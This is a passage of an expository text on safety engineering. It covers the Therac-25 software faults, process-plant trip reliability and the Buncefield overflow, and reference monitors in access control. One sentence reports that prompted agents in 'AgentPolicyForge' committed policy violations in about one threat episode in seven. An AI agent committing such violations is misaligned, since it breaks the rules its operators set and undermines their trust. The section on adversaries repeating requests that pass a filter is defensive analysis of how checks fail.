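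Skipping the check caused harm only if the turntable was out of position at the same moment, for instance because the operator had just used the mirror. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this was true of one set-up in 20. The probability of an overdose would then be 1 in 5,120 per set-up. Over 500 set-ups per machine, the probability of at least one overdose would be about 9% on any one machine and about 66% across all eleven. Most clinics would never have seen the fault, although an accident somewhere would have been more likely than not.

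Tests would probably have missed the fault too. A tester who deliberately left the turntable in the wrong place and gave the command once would have had a 255/256 chance of seeing the software correctly refuse. The tester would have needed 766 such attempts, at random moments, for a 95% chance of catching the fault. AECL told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned this, its quality assurance manager explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Ordinary use rarely combines a misplaced turntable with a keypress at the moment when the software skips the check.

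A design error caused the failure, though it looked random to everyone involved. AECL corrected the error by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass, so the program checked the turntable every time, as the rule had required.

### The editing fault at Tyler

The two accidents at Tyler had a different cause. The operator, who typed fast, entered "x" for X-ray by habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electron, and returned to the bottom of the screen. This took her less than 8 seconds.

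Two parts of the program used the mode she had entered. The part that positioned the turntable used her correction. The part that chose the beam settings had already read "x" and was setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds. It was supposed to check for changes while it waited, but because of a programming error it did so only during the first part of the wait. When it finished, the screen showed that data entry was complete, and the program went on with the turntable set for electrons and the beam set for X-rays. According to Leveson and Turner, the software seems to have had no check that compared the two.

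AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first accident without reproducing the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through what the operator had typed with her until they could produce the error message at will. It appeared only when the data was entered quickly, so a slow, careful tester would have missed it. Hager himself had to practice before he could type fast enough.

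As a stopgap, AECL wrote to all users telling them to pull the cap off the "cursor up" key and tape over its contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, objected that the letter did not describe the defect or mention the danger.

### The same error in the Therac-20

The Therac-25's programmer had also borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron mode. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 he used for teaching had the same problem. Its fuses and circuit breakers had always tripped when a new class of students started, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped tripping for months. Borger found that the students made many kinds of typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of corrections triggered the same software error as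 at Tyler and blew the fuses.

On the Therac-20, separate protective circuits kept the beam from coming on, so the error blew a fuse instead of killing a patient. This is unusually good evidence for the value of a hardware backstop, because the same error occurred on machines with and without one. The evidence covers only the editing fault, though, and Leveson and Turner do not report whether the Therac-20 also had the Yakima counter.

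The Therac-20's hardware also hid the software error, and nobody recognised it until people had died from it on the Therac-25. The Therac-20's record of no injuries was evidence about the whole machine, including its fuses, and gave no reason to trust its software without them. Leveson and Turner argue more generally that safety is a property of the system in which software is used, so software that was safe in one system may not be safe in another. The engineers of Ariane 5 ran into the same problem when they reused a function from Ariane 4.

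### Reliability figures without a basis

AECL had done a safety analysis in March 1983, before any of the accidents, using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a hazard and works back to the events that could cause it. The analyst assigns each basic event a probability, multiplying the probabilities where several independent events must happen together and adding them where any one event is enough. Adding is accurate when the probabilities are small.

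The tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of $10^{-11}$ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of $4\times10^{-9}$. The report justified neither figure. If the second figure is a chance per treatment, the computer would select the wrong mode on average once in 250 million treatments, but at Tyler it mixed up the two modes twice in three weeks.

The report assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It attributed computer errors to faulty hardware or to random disturbances such as stray particles. Its figures therefore covered, at best, the chance that a correct program would run on a malfunctioning computer. In both Tyler accidents and the second Yakima accident, the computer was working but the program was faulty.

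Leaving out a cause like this cannot be made up for by precision elsewhere. Let $H$ be a wrong mode caused by hardware and $S$ a wrong mode caused by a programming error. Either is enough, so

$$P(H \text{ or } S) \ge P(S),$$

however small $P(H)$ may be. AECL estimated $P(H)$ and presented it as the whole.

AECL made the second claim after the Hamilton accident. It could not reproduce what had happened but suspected that one of the turntable's three switches had briefly failed. Its engineers found that a single wrong switch signal could make the turntable's position ambiguous, and they improved the design so that it could tolerate one. AECL then told hospitals that the change had reduced the hazard by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000), but in its report to the FDA on the accident, it admitted that it could not be firm about the cause.

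Leveson and Turner guess that the figure of five orders of magnitude came from multiplying the failure probability of a switch, typically $10^{-5}$, into the rest of the calculation. If misleading the computer now takes a second, independent failure, the probability falls from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-10}$. But that improvement applies only to the switches. If software errors added a further $10^{-4}$ (an invented figure), the total hazard would have fallen only from $1.1\times10^{-4}$ to $1.0\times10^{-4}$, or about 9%. The FDA's Ed Miller later thought that the counter fault behind the Yakima accident had probably caused the Hamilton accident too. Leveson and Turner regard this as speculation but agree that software was the more likely cause. If it was, the new switches did not fix the problem.

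The claim also did harm by making hospital staff less likely to suspect the machine. AECL had modified the machine at Yakima in early September 1985. When a patient there developed striped burns that December, the staff considered her chemotherapy as a cause and even X-rayed her heating pad. The hospital's physicist later wrote that with such an improvement in safety, they did not believe the accelerator could have malfunctioned. AECL answered their enquiry with a letter saying that no malfunction could have caused the injury. The first Tyler accident happened less than a month later.

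A later safety analysis did include software and assigned every kind of software error the same rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, based on the machine's history. This rate was far less optimistic than the 1983 figures, but Leveson and Turner compare using it for every kind of error to assigning one failure rate to every possible fault in a car.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that nobody can assess specific software flaws probabilistically, and that anyone who could would need to know so much about the flaw that they might as well fix it. The Yakima counter supports her argument. The 1/256 chance of a skipped check is exact, but one can calculate it only after finding the faulty line, and by then the correction is trivial. Failure rates are better founded for parts that wear out, such as those in process plants. For software, Leveson recommends designing for the worst case instead of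 relying on probabilities, so that no single error can cause a catastrophe.

### What the regulators required

People had been asking for independent protection well before the last accidents. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer to sense the turntable's position independently of the computer. That November, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to add an independent interlock and to make dose faults stop the treatment completely. AECL did not fit an interlock at the time, and it kept the option to resume after a pause but cut the number of attempts from five to three.

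The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and demanded a plan of corrections. AECL's first plan consisted mostly of software changes, with one new circuit that could shut off the beam by itself. In September the company wrote that the plan improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". The second Yakima overdose came four months later, but AECL had not yet installed the changes, so the accident did not test that claim. The company's quality assurance manager maintained that the changes would have prevented it.

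In an internal memorandum of February 1987, the FDA conceded that its staff could not find every way the software might fail. The agency no longer wanted to rely on finding the errors, so that month it told AECL to advise hospitals against routine use of the machine and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. Canada took similar action. The advice against routine use stood until August.

AECL issued the final plan in July 1987. It corrected the known software faults and made more than twenty other software changes, but its main protective measures no longer depended on the program being right:

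- A separate circuit measures each pulse of radiation and shuts off the beam after a single excessive one. Previously it had taken three high readings in a row, or about 0.3 seconds.
- A potentiometer shows the operator exactly where the turntable is.
- An interlock tied to the bending magnet keeps X-ray mode from starting unless the target and filter are in place.
- The beam cannot come on with the turntable in the mirror position or between positions.
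- After any dose fault, the operator has to enter the whole treatment again.

The single-pulse circuit responds to the radiation rather than to counters, cursors or modes, so it also covers software errors that nobody has found yet, though it lets one bad pulse through. Hardware can have design errors too. When the FDA reviewed the description of the turntable interlock, it found "high" signals where there should have been "low" ones, and the reverse. But such a circuit has few parts and few ways to fail, and a reviewer can check it line by line.

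AECL also hired an outside consultant to inspect the most critical parts of the software. The consultant found no way for the code to go wrong in three functions, including the one that shuts off the beam. Leveson and Turner doubt that anyone could reach that conclusion about a program of this design. The consultant also found no errors in the code for scanning the electron beam and selecting its energy, but that code was too complex to inspire much confidence. AECL added interlocks independent of the computer for both functions.

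## Process plant trips: fixed logic with a measured failure rate

Refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots routinely have the kind of independent protection that regulators had to press AECL to add. This equipment, called a trip, shuts a process down when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Engineers estimate how often a trip will fail to act, and unlike AECL, they can base the estimate on how many similar switches and valves have failed in service.

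### Sensor, logic and valve

The technical name for a trip is a safety instrumented function. It consists of a sensor, a logic solver and a final element, usually a valve. On a petrol tank that fills from a pipeline, the sensor might be a switch near the top of the tank, the logic solver a relay or a small safety computer, and the final element a valve on the inlet pipe. If $h$ is the level and $h_{\max}$ the limit, the rule is

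$$h \ge h_{\max} \rightarrow \text{inlet valve closed}.$$

The logic solver has no input for how urgent the delivery is or who ordered it. In a typical design, compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, and the air stays in only while the logic solver supplies a current. A cut cable or a failed compressor therefore closes the valve. But a valve can seize open without any sign.

The basic process control system, which is separate from the trip, runs the plant from hour to hour. It measures levels and temperatures, adjusts pumps and valves, and sounds alarms for the operators. Engineers give the trip its own sensor and logic, and where possible its own valve, because the plant often needs the trip when ordinary control has failed. If both systems shared a level gauge that stuck at 60%, the control system would keep filling the tank, and the trip would do nothing because it would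 also read 60%, which is below its limit. Separation also lets operators change control settings every day without being able to change the trip's limit, which should require a formal review.

### Probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a protective function does not act when it is needed. IEC 61508 and its counterpart for the process industries, IEC 61511, divide the average PFD into four ranges, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD.

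| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply to functions that face a demand no more than once a year. For functions that face more frequent demands, the standards instead limit dangerous failures per hour, because a broken function would usually face a demand long before its next test. The calculation covers only random hardware failures. The standards address design errors by prescribing methods of specifying, building and checking that are stricter at higher levels.

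Self-diagnosis detects some dangerous failures. The rest stay hidden until a real demand or a proof test, in which a technician deliberately exercises the function. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of these undetected dangerous failures and $T$ the time between proof tests. A single channel, which is one complete chain of sensor, logic and valve, fails if any of its parts fails, so its failure rate is the sum of theirs. For example, if the rates are $0.3\times10^{-6}$ per hour for the sensor, $0.1\times10^{-6}$ for the logic and $0.6\times10^{-6}$ for the valve, then $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ per hour.

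One such channel would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. No plant can wait that long to check the figure, but a company with a hundred channels would see a dangerous failure about every 14 months and could measure the rate from those failures.

Just after a successful test, the channel works. By time $t$ after the test, it has failed with probability $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, which is very close to $\lambda t$ when $\lambda t$ is small. A demand may come at any moment between two tests, so the average PFD is

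$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

With a test every year, $T$ is 8,760 hours and the average PFD is $4.4\times10^{-3}$, or about one failure in 230 demands, which is SIL 2. With a test every five years, the same equipment has an average PFD of $2.2\times10^{-2}$, or about one failure in 46 demands, which is only SIL 1. It drops out of SIL 2 once the interval between tests exceeds 20,000 hours, or roughly 27 months.

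The probability of failure on demand rises steadily between tests, from almost zero just after one test to $\lambda T$, twice the average, just before the next. If demands tend to come late in the interval, the average understates the risk that the trip will fail when needed.

The formula holds only if each test finds every hidden failure. Suppose a yearly test operates a level switch electrically but never lifts its float, and so misses 10% of the dangerous failures. Those failures remain until the plant replaces the equipment after ten years. The failures that the test can find contribute $3.9\times10^{-3}$ to the total, and the ones it misses contribute $4.4\times10^{-3}$, which is more than half.

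It also assumes that the technician leaves the function working. If each test has a probability $q$ of leaving it disabled until the next one, then

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx q + \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

Testing more often reduces the second term but not the first. With $q$ at just 1%, the channel tested yearly falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

### What a second channel adds

Engineers can lower the PFD by installing a second channel, so that either one can stop the flow by itself. But one cause can disable both channels, as with the lift's two door switches. For example, a technician might set both channels' switches to the same wrong height, frost might freeze both valves, or both sensors might come from one faulty batch. Engineers call these common-cause failures and write $\beta$ for their share of all dangerous failures.

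Take $\beta = 10\%$. Each channel then fails separately at a rate of $0.9\lambda$, and a shared failure takes out both at a rate of $0.1\lambda$. By time $t$, both have failed separately with probability $(0.9\lambda t)^2$, and the average of that over the test interval is $(0.9\lambda T)^2/3$. With yearly tests,

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{(0.9\lambda T)^2}{3}+\frac{0.1\lambda T}{2} = 2.1\times10^{-5}+4.4\times10^{-4} \approx 4.6\times10^{-4}.$$

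The second channel cuts the PFD by a factor of about 9.5, into the SIL 3 band. More than 95% of the remaining PFD comes from shared failures. Two fully independent channels would have a PFD of $2.6\times10^{-5}$, about 18 times lower. A third identical channel would only reduce the PFD from $4.6\times10^{-4}$ to $4.4\times10^{-4}$, so the money is better spent on reducing $\beta$, for instance by using two different kinds of sensor or by having different people test them on different days.

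(The 3 in the first term is there because both channels age together. Multiplying the two single-channel averages would give a 4, and would overlook that both are most likely to be broken at the same time, shortly before a test.)

$\beta$ is the weak point of the calculation. A company with a hundred channels can count single failures, but it will see few shared ones, so its engineers mostly estimate $\beta$ from checklists about how the channels differ. The result for two channels is therefore less well founded than the result for one, even though it is smaller.

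### Layers of protection

Plants seldom depend on one safeguard, so analysts use layer of protection analysis to check whether the safeguards together are enough. They multiply the yearly frequency of a failure that could lead to an accident by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each independent layer that could prevent the accident. If the result is above the frequency the company will accept, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

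Suppose a petrol tank's level control fails during filling once in ten years, and the company accepts an overflow at most once in 10,000 years. An alarm from a separate gauge alerts an operator, who succeeds in stopping the flow nine times in ten. The single-channel trip, tested yearly, is the backup if the operator fails.

| Safeguards counted | Overflows per year | One overflow in |
|---|---|---|
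| none | 0.1 | 10 years |
| operator | 0.01 | 100 years |
| trip | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | 2,300 years |
| operator and trip | $4.4\times10^{-5}$ | 23,000 years |

An operator who fails one time in ten would be far too unreliable as the only protection, since a depot with 20 such tanks would have an overflow every five years. But the tank meets its target only when the analyst counts the operator as well as the trip, in which case a PFD of $10^{-2}$ is enough for the trip. Without the operator, the trip would need a PFD of $10^{-3}$ or less, which means SIL 3 and probably a second channel.

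Under IEC 61511, a control loop in the ordinary control system can count for a risk reduction factor of at most 10, however good its record, unless the company builds and maintains that system to the safety standard. The analyst must also assume that ordinary control fails dangerously at least $10^{-5}$ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. These limits reflect how little anyone can know about design errors in a system that staff constantly modify.

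An operator's response usually gets the same factor of 10, partly because the alarm travels through the ordinary control system. The operator must also notice the alarm, know what to do, and have the time and means to do it. The factor is a convention, and nobody has measured it for the particular control room.

So a safety calculation can include a tendency, as long as it is given a modest value and backed by a firmer safeguard. The prompted agents in *AgentPolicyForge* committed violations in about one threat episode in seven and would narrowly fail to qualify for even that value.

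The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of each other and of the initial failure. If the alarm relies on the gauge that stuck, it will not sound, and the operator's PFD is 1 instead of 0.1. The table's last row then matches the row above it.

### Buncefield, 2005

The Buncefield depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London, was the fifth largest fuel distribution site in the United Kingdom. The official account of its destruction is *Buncefield*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency, which together regulate major hazards as the Competent Authority. They could not publish the underlying causes until the criminal cases ended in 2010.

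Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres. It belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd, a joint venture of Total and Chevron, and Total's staff ran the site. The tank had a gauge that displayed the level in the control room and could trigger three alarms, each set at a higher level than the last. An independent high-level switch, set above all three, was supposed to sound a final alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

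At 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005, unleaded petrol began flowing from a pipeline into Tank 912. At 03:05 on Sunday the level reading stopped rising, although the tank continued to fill. All three alarms depended on that reading, so none of them could sound. The supervisors were used to filling tanks until an alarm sounded. The control room had a single screen for the gauging system, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others.

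The petrol rose past the independent switch, but the switch didn't respond. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. A white cloud of vapour spread in the still air until it was about 360 metres across. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers noticed it and warned the staff. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by then.

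The explosion injured over 40 people. Nobody died, but the neighbouring industrial estate would have been much busier on a weekday. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days.

#### The gauge

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week, compared with the one failure of level control in ten years used in the example above. Supervisors often noticed and freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, so it didn't threaten an overflow every time it stuck. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody established why the gauge kept sticking.

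Supervisors entered some of these faults in their records but not in the site's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they occurred. Supervisors spent about 15 unpaid minutes on handovers between 12-hour shifts, and the handover form had no place for information about the pipeline filling Tank 912. It was therefore easy to lose track of a fault that staff had temporarily cleared.

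Comparing the reading with the delivery would have revealed the fault during the night, because the level in a tank receiving petrol should not stay constant. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauging system could compare the movement an operator had entered with the actual movement of the level and raise an alarm if they differed. Apparently, nobody had set up this function correctly for Tank 912 that weekend.

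#### The switch and its padlock

The tank's roof floated on the petrol. When it reached the switch, it was supposed to lift a hanging weight, which raised a magnet and triggered the shutdown. A lever on the outside allowed technicians to test this without filling the tank:

- With the lever horizontal, the switch was in service.
- Raising the lever triggered the alarm circuit, as a rising roof would have done.
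- Lowering the lever tested the switch in tanks where it guarded against a low level. On a tank where it guarded against a high level, this position disabled it.

A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal. Without it, a technician could leave the lever down, or the lever could drop by itself. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain this to Motherwell, which installed the switch on 1 July 2004. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to deter tampering, and did not fit it.

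The periodic tests made matters worse, because a test could succeed and then leave the switch disabled. A technician raised the lever, the alarm sounded, and the test was recorded as showing a working switch, which was true at that moment. Afterwards the lever stayed down or was free to fall, and until the tank was full, no signal in the control room showed whether the switch was disabled. In the formula for a single channel, the fault was in $q$, the chance that a test leaves the function disabled, and better parts or more frequent tests would not have reduced it. A second switch of the same type, maintained by the same technicians, would probably have had the same fault.

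Each organisation relied on another to understand the switch. TAV knew that customers used its switches at hazardous sites but did not ask what this one was for. Motherwell relied on TAV for information but did not ask for it, and the site's managers relied on Motherwell. The managers' own safety report called for a review whenever critical equipment was replaced, but they did not carry one out. The Joint Research Centre notes that technicians could not check the original switches from the early 1980s, so the ability to test the new one was meant as an improvement.

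IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, describes operating staff who had no confidence in the switches even though the switches had passed their maintenance tests. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. Managers had recently given the contractor's staff a good score in a performance evaluation, but the evaluation covered whether they wore the right protective equipment.

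#### The remaining safeguards

The tank at Buncefield overflowed two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, which was ample time for an operator to respond to an alarm. But even on nights when the gauge worked, the operators' response was not reliable enough to count as a risk reduction factor of 10. Each of the eight supervisors used the alarms in his own way. When storage was short, they sometimes let the level rise past the highest of the three alarms, so an alarm did not always mean that something was wrong.

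The supervisors also had no good way to stop the flow. Their screen showed a red emergency "stop" button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop two of the three pipelines, including the one filling Tank 912, they had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline filling Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres per hour, and the supervisors did not know.

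The last barrier was the bund, a wall around the tank to contain a spill. It should have kept fuel and firefighting foam off the surrounding land, though it could not have prevented the explosion because a bund cannot hold back vapour. Several bunds leaked at joints that lacked metal seals and where pipes passed through the walls. Contaminated liquid reached the chalk aquifer below the site.

On paper, Tank 912 had three alarms, a person to respond to them, an independent trip and a bund. On the night, a stuck gauge disabled all three alarms, so the person had no warning to respond to, and the trip was already out of action. The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge increased dependence on the switch, and the disabled switch increased dependence on the gauge. Nobody in management considered the two together. Auditors had checked whether procedures existed, but not whether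 staff followed them.

The courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. Total was fined £2.6 million and Motherwell £1,000. TAV added a pin to the switch that keeps the lever from going below the horizontal. The pin makes the dangerous position impossible, whereas the padlock prevented it only if somebody remembered to put it back.

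The Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* emphasized keeping fuel inside the tanks and called for high-integrity systems to do so. The Competent Authority repeated a lesson from the Texas City refinery explosion of March 2005: protection should not rely on operators responding to alarms, and overfill protection should be independent of everyday monitoring. Buncefield's switch was designed to be independent of the gauge, but the accident showed that an independent layer is of little use if nobody can tell whether it is working.

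### False alarms and voting

A spurious trip, one that acts when nothing is wrong, interrupts production, and stopping and restarting a plant carries risks of its own. Staff at Buncefield believed they had to give priority to two of the pipelines because slowing or stopping them might bring the site a financial penalty. Staff under that kind of pressure will soon resent a switch that often shuts the pipeline for no reason.

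Adding a second channel that can trip the plant alone makes this worse, because either one can now raise a false alarm. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but means that a single dead channel blocks the trip. The usual compromise is two-out-of-three voting. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the demands for a trip from three channels, the plant trips when

$$(a\wedge b)\vee(a\wedge c)\vee(b\wedge c),$$

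where $\vee$ means "or". One broken channel can then neither cause a trip nor prevent one.

The following figures use the same $\lambda$ and yearly tests as before, with 10% of failures again shared between channels. The added assumptions are that each channel raises a false alarm once in ten years, that a tenth of these alarms affect all channels together, and that staff repair a channel within a day.

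| Arrangement | Average PFD | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| one channel | $4.4\times10^{-3}$ | one in 10 years |
| either of two | $4.6\times10^{-4}$ | one in 5 years |
| both of two | $8.3\times10^{-3}$ | one in 100 years |
| two of three | $5.0\times10^{-4}$ | one in 100 years |

Two-out-of-three voting protects almost as well as "either of two" voting and causes about a twentieth as many spurious trips, but it requires buying, testing and repairing a third channel. Many plants save money by voting on three sensors that share one valve. With the failure rate assumed earlier, that valve alone has an average PFD of $2.6\times10^{-3}$, so no arrangement of sensors can raise the function above SIL 2.

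### Bypasses

Technicians often need to test or repair a trip while the plant keeps running, so they bypass it, temporarily preventing it from acting. During a bypass its PFD is 1. Eight hours of bypass a year add about $9\times10^{-4}$ to the average PFD, which usually leaves a SIL 2 function within SIL 2. A week of bypass a year adds $1.9\times10^{-2}$, more than four times the contribution from the yearly tested channel's hidden failures, and lowers the function to SIL 1.

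Good practice therefore treats a bypass as a change to the plant's protection. Someone other than the technician authorises it for a fixed period. While it is active, a light or message shows in the control room and the plant has substitute protection, such as a person with a radio who watches a local gauge and can stop the flow. When the period ends, a second person confirms that the function is back in service. The engineers must also decide in advance whether, when one of three voting sensors is out for repair, a trip requires a signal from one or both of the others.

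The lowered lever at Buncefield was in effect a bypass that nobody had authorised, recorded or noticed. The site also operated with bypasses that people did know about. By the first week of April 2004, staff knew that the old switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank until the new switch arrived in July. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had operated for at least nine months without a working switch. If a function is missing for nine months of a year, its average PFD for that year is at least 0.75, which is far outside any SIL, even if the manufacturer has a certificate for the device.

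### Editions in force in 2026

The conference paper *Functional safety* (2016) traces IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 to guidance from the 1980s and 1990s on random and systematic failures. Their first editions appeared in 1998 and 2003, respectively.

The second edition of IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC (2010), published in April 2010, is still in force in 2026. Electrosuisse's *Jahresbericht 2025 TK 065* (2026), the annual report of a Swiss standards committee, records that the national committees approved the drafts of all seven parts of a third edition, with American and Dutch votes against Part 1, and that a final draft now exists. Voting on the new Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026, according to its catalogue entry, IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new text distinguishes more clearly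 between the level a function requires and the protection against design errors that its builders have achieved. Part 2 gains requirements on common-cause failures.

The current edition of IEC 61511 is the second, published in 2016. Part 1, which contains the requirements, is now at edition 2.1, which incorporates an amendment (IEC, 2017). IEC (2026) sells the complete set as a package dated February 2026, but the parts in it are the existing ones. Work on a revision has begun, and Electrosuisse reported that a first committee draft was planned for August 2026.

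## Access control: a check that no request can go around

Interlocks and plant trips guard against wear, mistakes and bad luck, but a check inside a computer may also have to stop someone who is trying to get past it. Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with which users and programs may read, change or run what. In the 1970s, engineers in this field worked out what a check needs in order to stop someone who has studied it.

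### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so that it would not have to run separate machines or clear everyone to the highest level. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for a panel of specialists that no commercial system could do this safely if users could write their own programs. Locked rooms and encrypted telephone lines keep strangers out, but the panel was worried about a legitimate user whose program takes over the operating system, the software that controls the machine and runs everything else.

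Its proposal centred on the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what its user may do. One can write the list as a table, called an access matrix:

| | payroll file | menu file | printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | read, write | read | use |
| Ben | | read, write | use |

A blank cell means refusal. Anderson demands three things of the mechanism that does the checking:

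- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it. If the designers exempt some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must be tamper-proof and small too.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The first two are also among the six requirements in the first section. The mechanism must be small because nobody could establish that a large one worked, even if it worked perfectly.

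Anderson applied the three demands to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program in its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times.

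The concept relies on other measures to identify each user correctly, keep the hardware working, and secure the building and communication lines. A dishonest programmer could also hide a way in while writing the monitor, so the panel wanted staff with security clearances to write it in a secure environment.

### Four design principles

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Four of them bear directly on whether a check can enforce a rule.

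Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder extend this beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The two railway failures described earlier happened at such moments. The loose wire at Clapham came from a rewiring job, and the Cambrian line lost its speed restrictions during a restart.

Refusal by default means that the system lists what it permits and refuses the rest. Suppose an administrator sets up 1,000 files and overlooks five of them. If the system lists permissions, nobody can open those five, and their users complain the same day. If it lists prohibitions, everybody can open them and nobody has a reason to complain. (Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle "fail-safe defaults". It concerns requests that nobody thought about, not breakdowns of the control itself.)

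Least privilege means giving each program and user only the access needed for the job. This limits the damage from an error. It also shortens the investigation when somebody misuses a privilege, because fewer programs could have done it.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this because ordinary use does not reveal an unwanted route to a file, since users do not normally try to open files they have no right to. So somebody has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is practical only if there are few lines.

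Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings and do not claim that a good design never breaks one. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counts least privilege among the staples of security practice but says that simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". Anderson's requirements depend most on those two principles.

### One request, from program to decision

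Suppose Ben runs a program that tries to read the payroll file. The part of the operating system that decides is now usually called the kernel (Saltzer and Schroeder call it the supervisor). In a simple design like theirs, the request goes through these steps:

1. Ben's program runs in an unprivileged state. The hardware compares every memory address it uses with two stored numbers, a starting address and a length. If these are 40,000 and 10,000, the program can reach addresses 40,000 to 49,999 and nothing else. The kernel and its tables lie outside that range, and the program cannot operate the disk by itself.
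2. To ask for the file, the program puts the file's name and the word "read" in its own memory and executes a special instruction. This instruction switches the processor to the privileged state and, in the same step, jumps to an entry point that the kernel has fixed in advance. The program therefore never runs its own code with the kernel's privileges.
3. The kernel looks up in its own table whose program made the request. It ignores anything the program claims about this.
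4. The kernel looks for "read" in Ben's cell for the payroll file. The cell is blank, so the decision is no.
5. The kernel switches the processor back to the unprivileged state and returns an error. For Ana's program, it would have fetched the data first.

Step 4 works the same way whether the program is buggy, hostile or very persuasive. The guarantee depends on every step, however. If programs could write to the kernel's table, they could make step 3 identify the wrong person, and if the disk accepted commands directly from programs, Ben's program could bypass the check. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that the hardware that separates users from each other also protects the kernel from all of them, so one small mechanism is enough for both.

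### Why a rate means little against an adversary

The failure rate of a valve in a chemical plant is useful because the conditions that would overfill the tank don't depend on whether the valve is stuck. An adversary, however, can choose to attack when a control has failed. Anderson traced the weakness of the systems of 1972 to designers who had assumed that any violation would be an accident, and so had built controls that stopped only accidents.

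Take a filter that stops 99% of bad requests drawn at random, and assume that it always gives the same answer to the same request. Now let one person send it bad requests at random until one gets through, and then keep repeating that one. On average, the filter stops 99 requests before it lets one pass, and after that it stops none. In $N$ attempts, the expected number it stops is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} 0.99^k = 99\,\bigl(1-0.99^N\bigr),$$

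which never exceeds 99, however large $N$ becomes.

| Bad requests sent | Let through, all drawn at random | Let through, sender repeats what works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9,901 |

The filter is the same in both columns, but it stops about 1% of the second sender's 10,000 requests instead of 99%. Other people can also copy a request that works without having to search for one themselves.

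Enforcement requires consistency, which is useful when the predicate is right. But when the predicate is wrong for some input, consistency helps the adversary, because that input gets through every time. A filter that decided afresh each time, with a 1% chance of error, would let through only about 10 of 1,000 requests it should block, even if they were all identical, though a single one could be enough to empty an account.

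A rate can still hold against an adversary if the defender supplies the randomness. Saltzer and Schroeder use the example of a four-letter password. There are $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possibilities, and if the system picks the password at random, no guess is better than any other. Someone typing a guess every ten seconds would need up to 53 days to try them all, while a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second. In both cases the defender can calculate in advance how much protection the password gives. Most access checks don't allow such a calculation. Trying the possibilities in order doesn't work against them, so an adversary waits for a hardware fault or looks for a programming error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes.

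Testing has the same problem. "Tiger teams" of specialists had tried to break into the Air Force's computers. Anderson notes that no known team had failed, but that a failure would have left the system's security unknown, because a better team might have succeeded. The argument for a small reference monitor is that people can examine the mechanism itself instead of sampling its behaviour.

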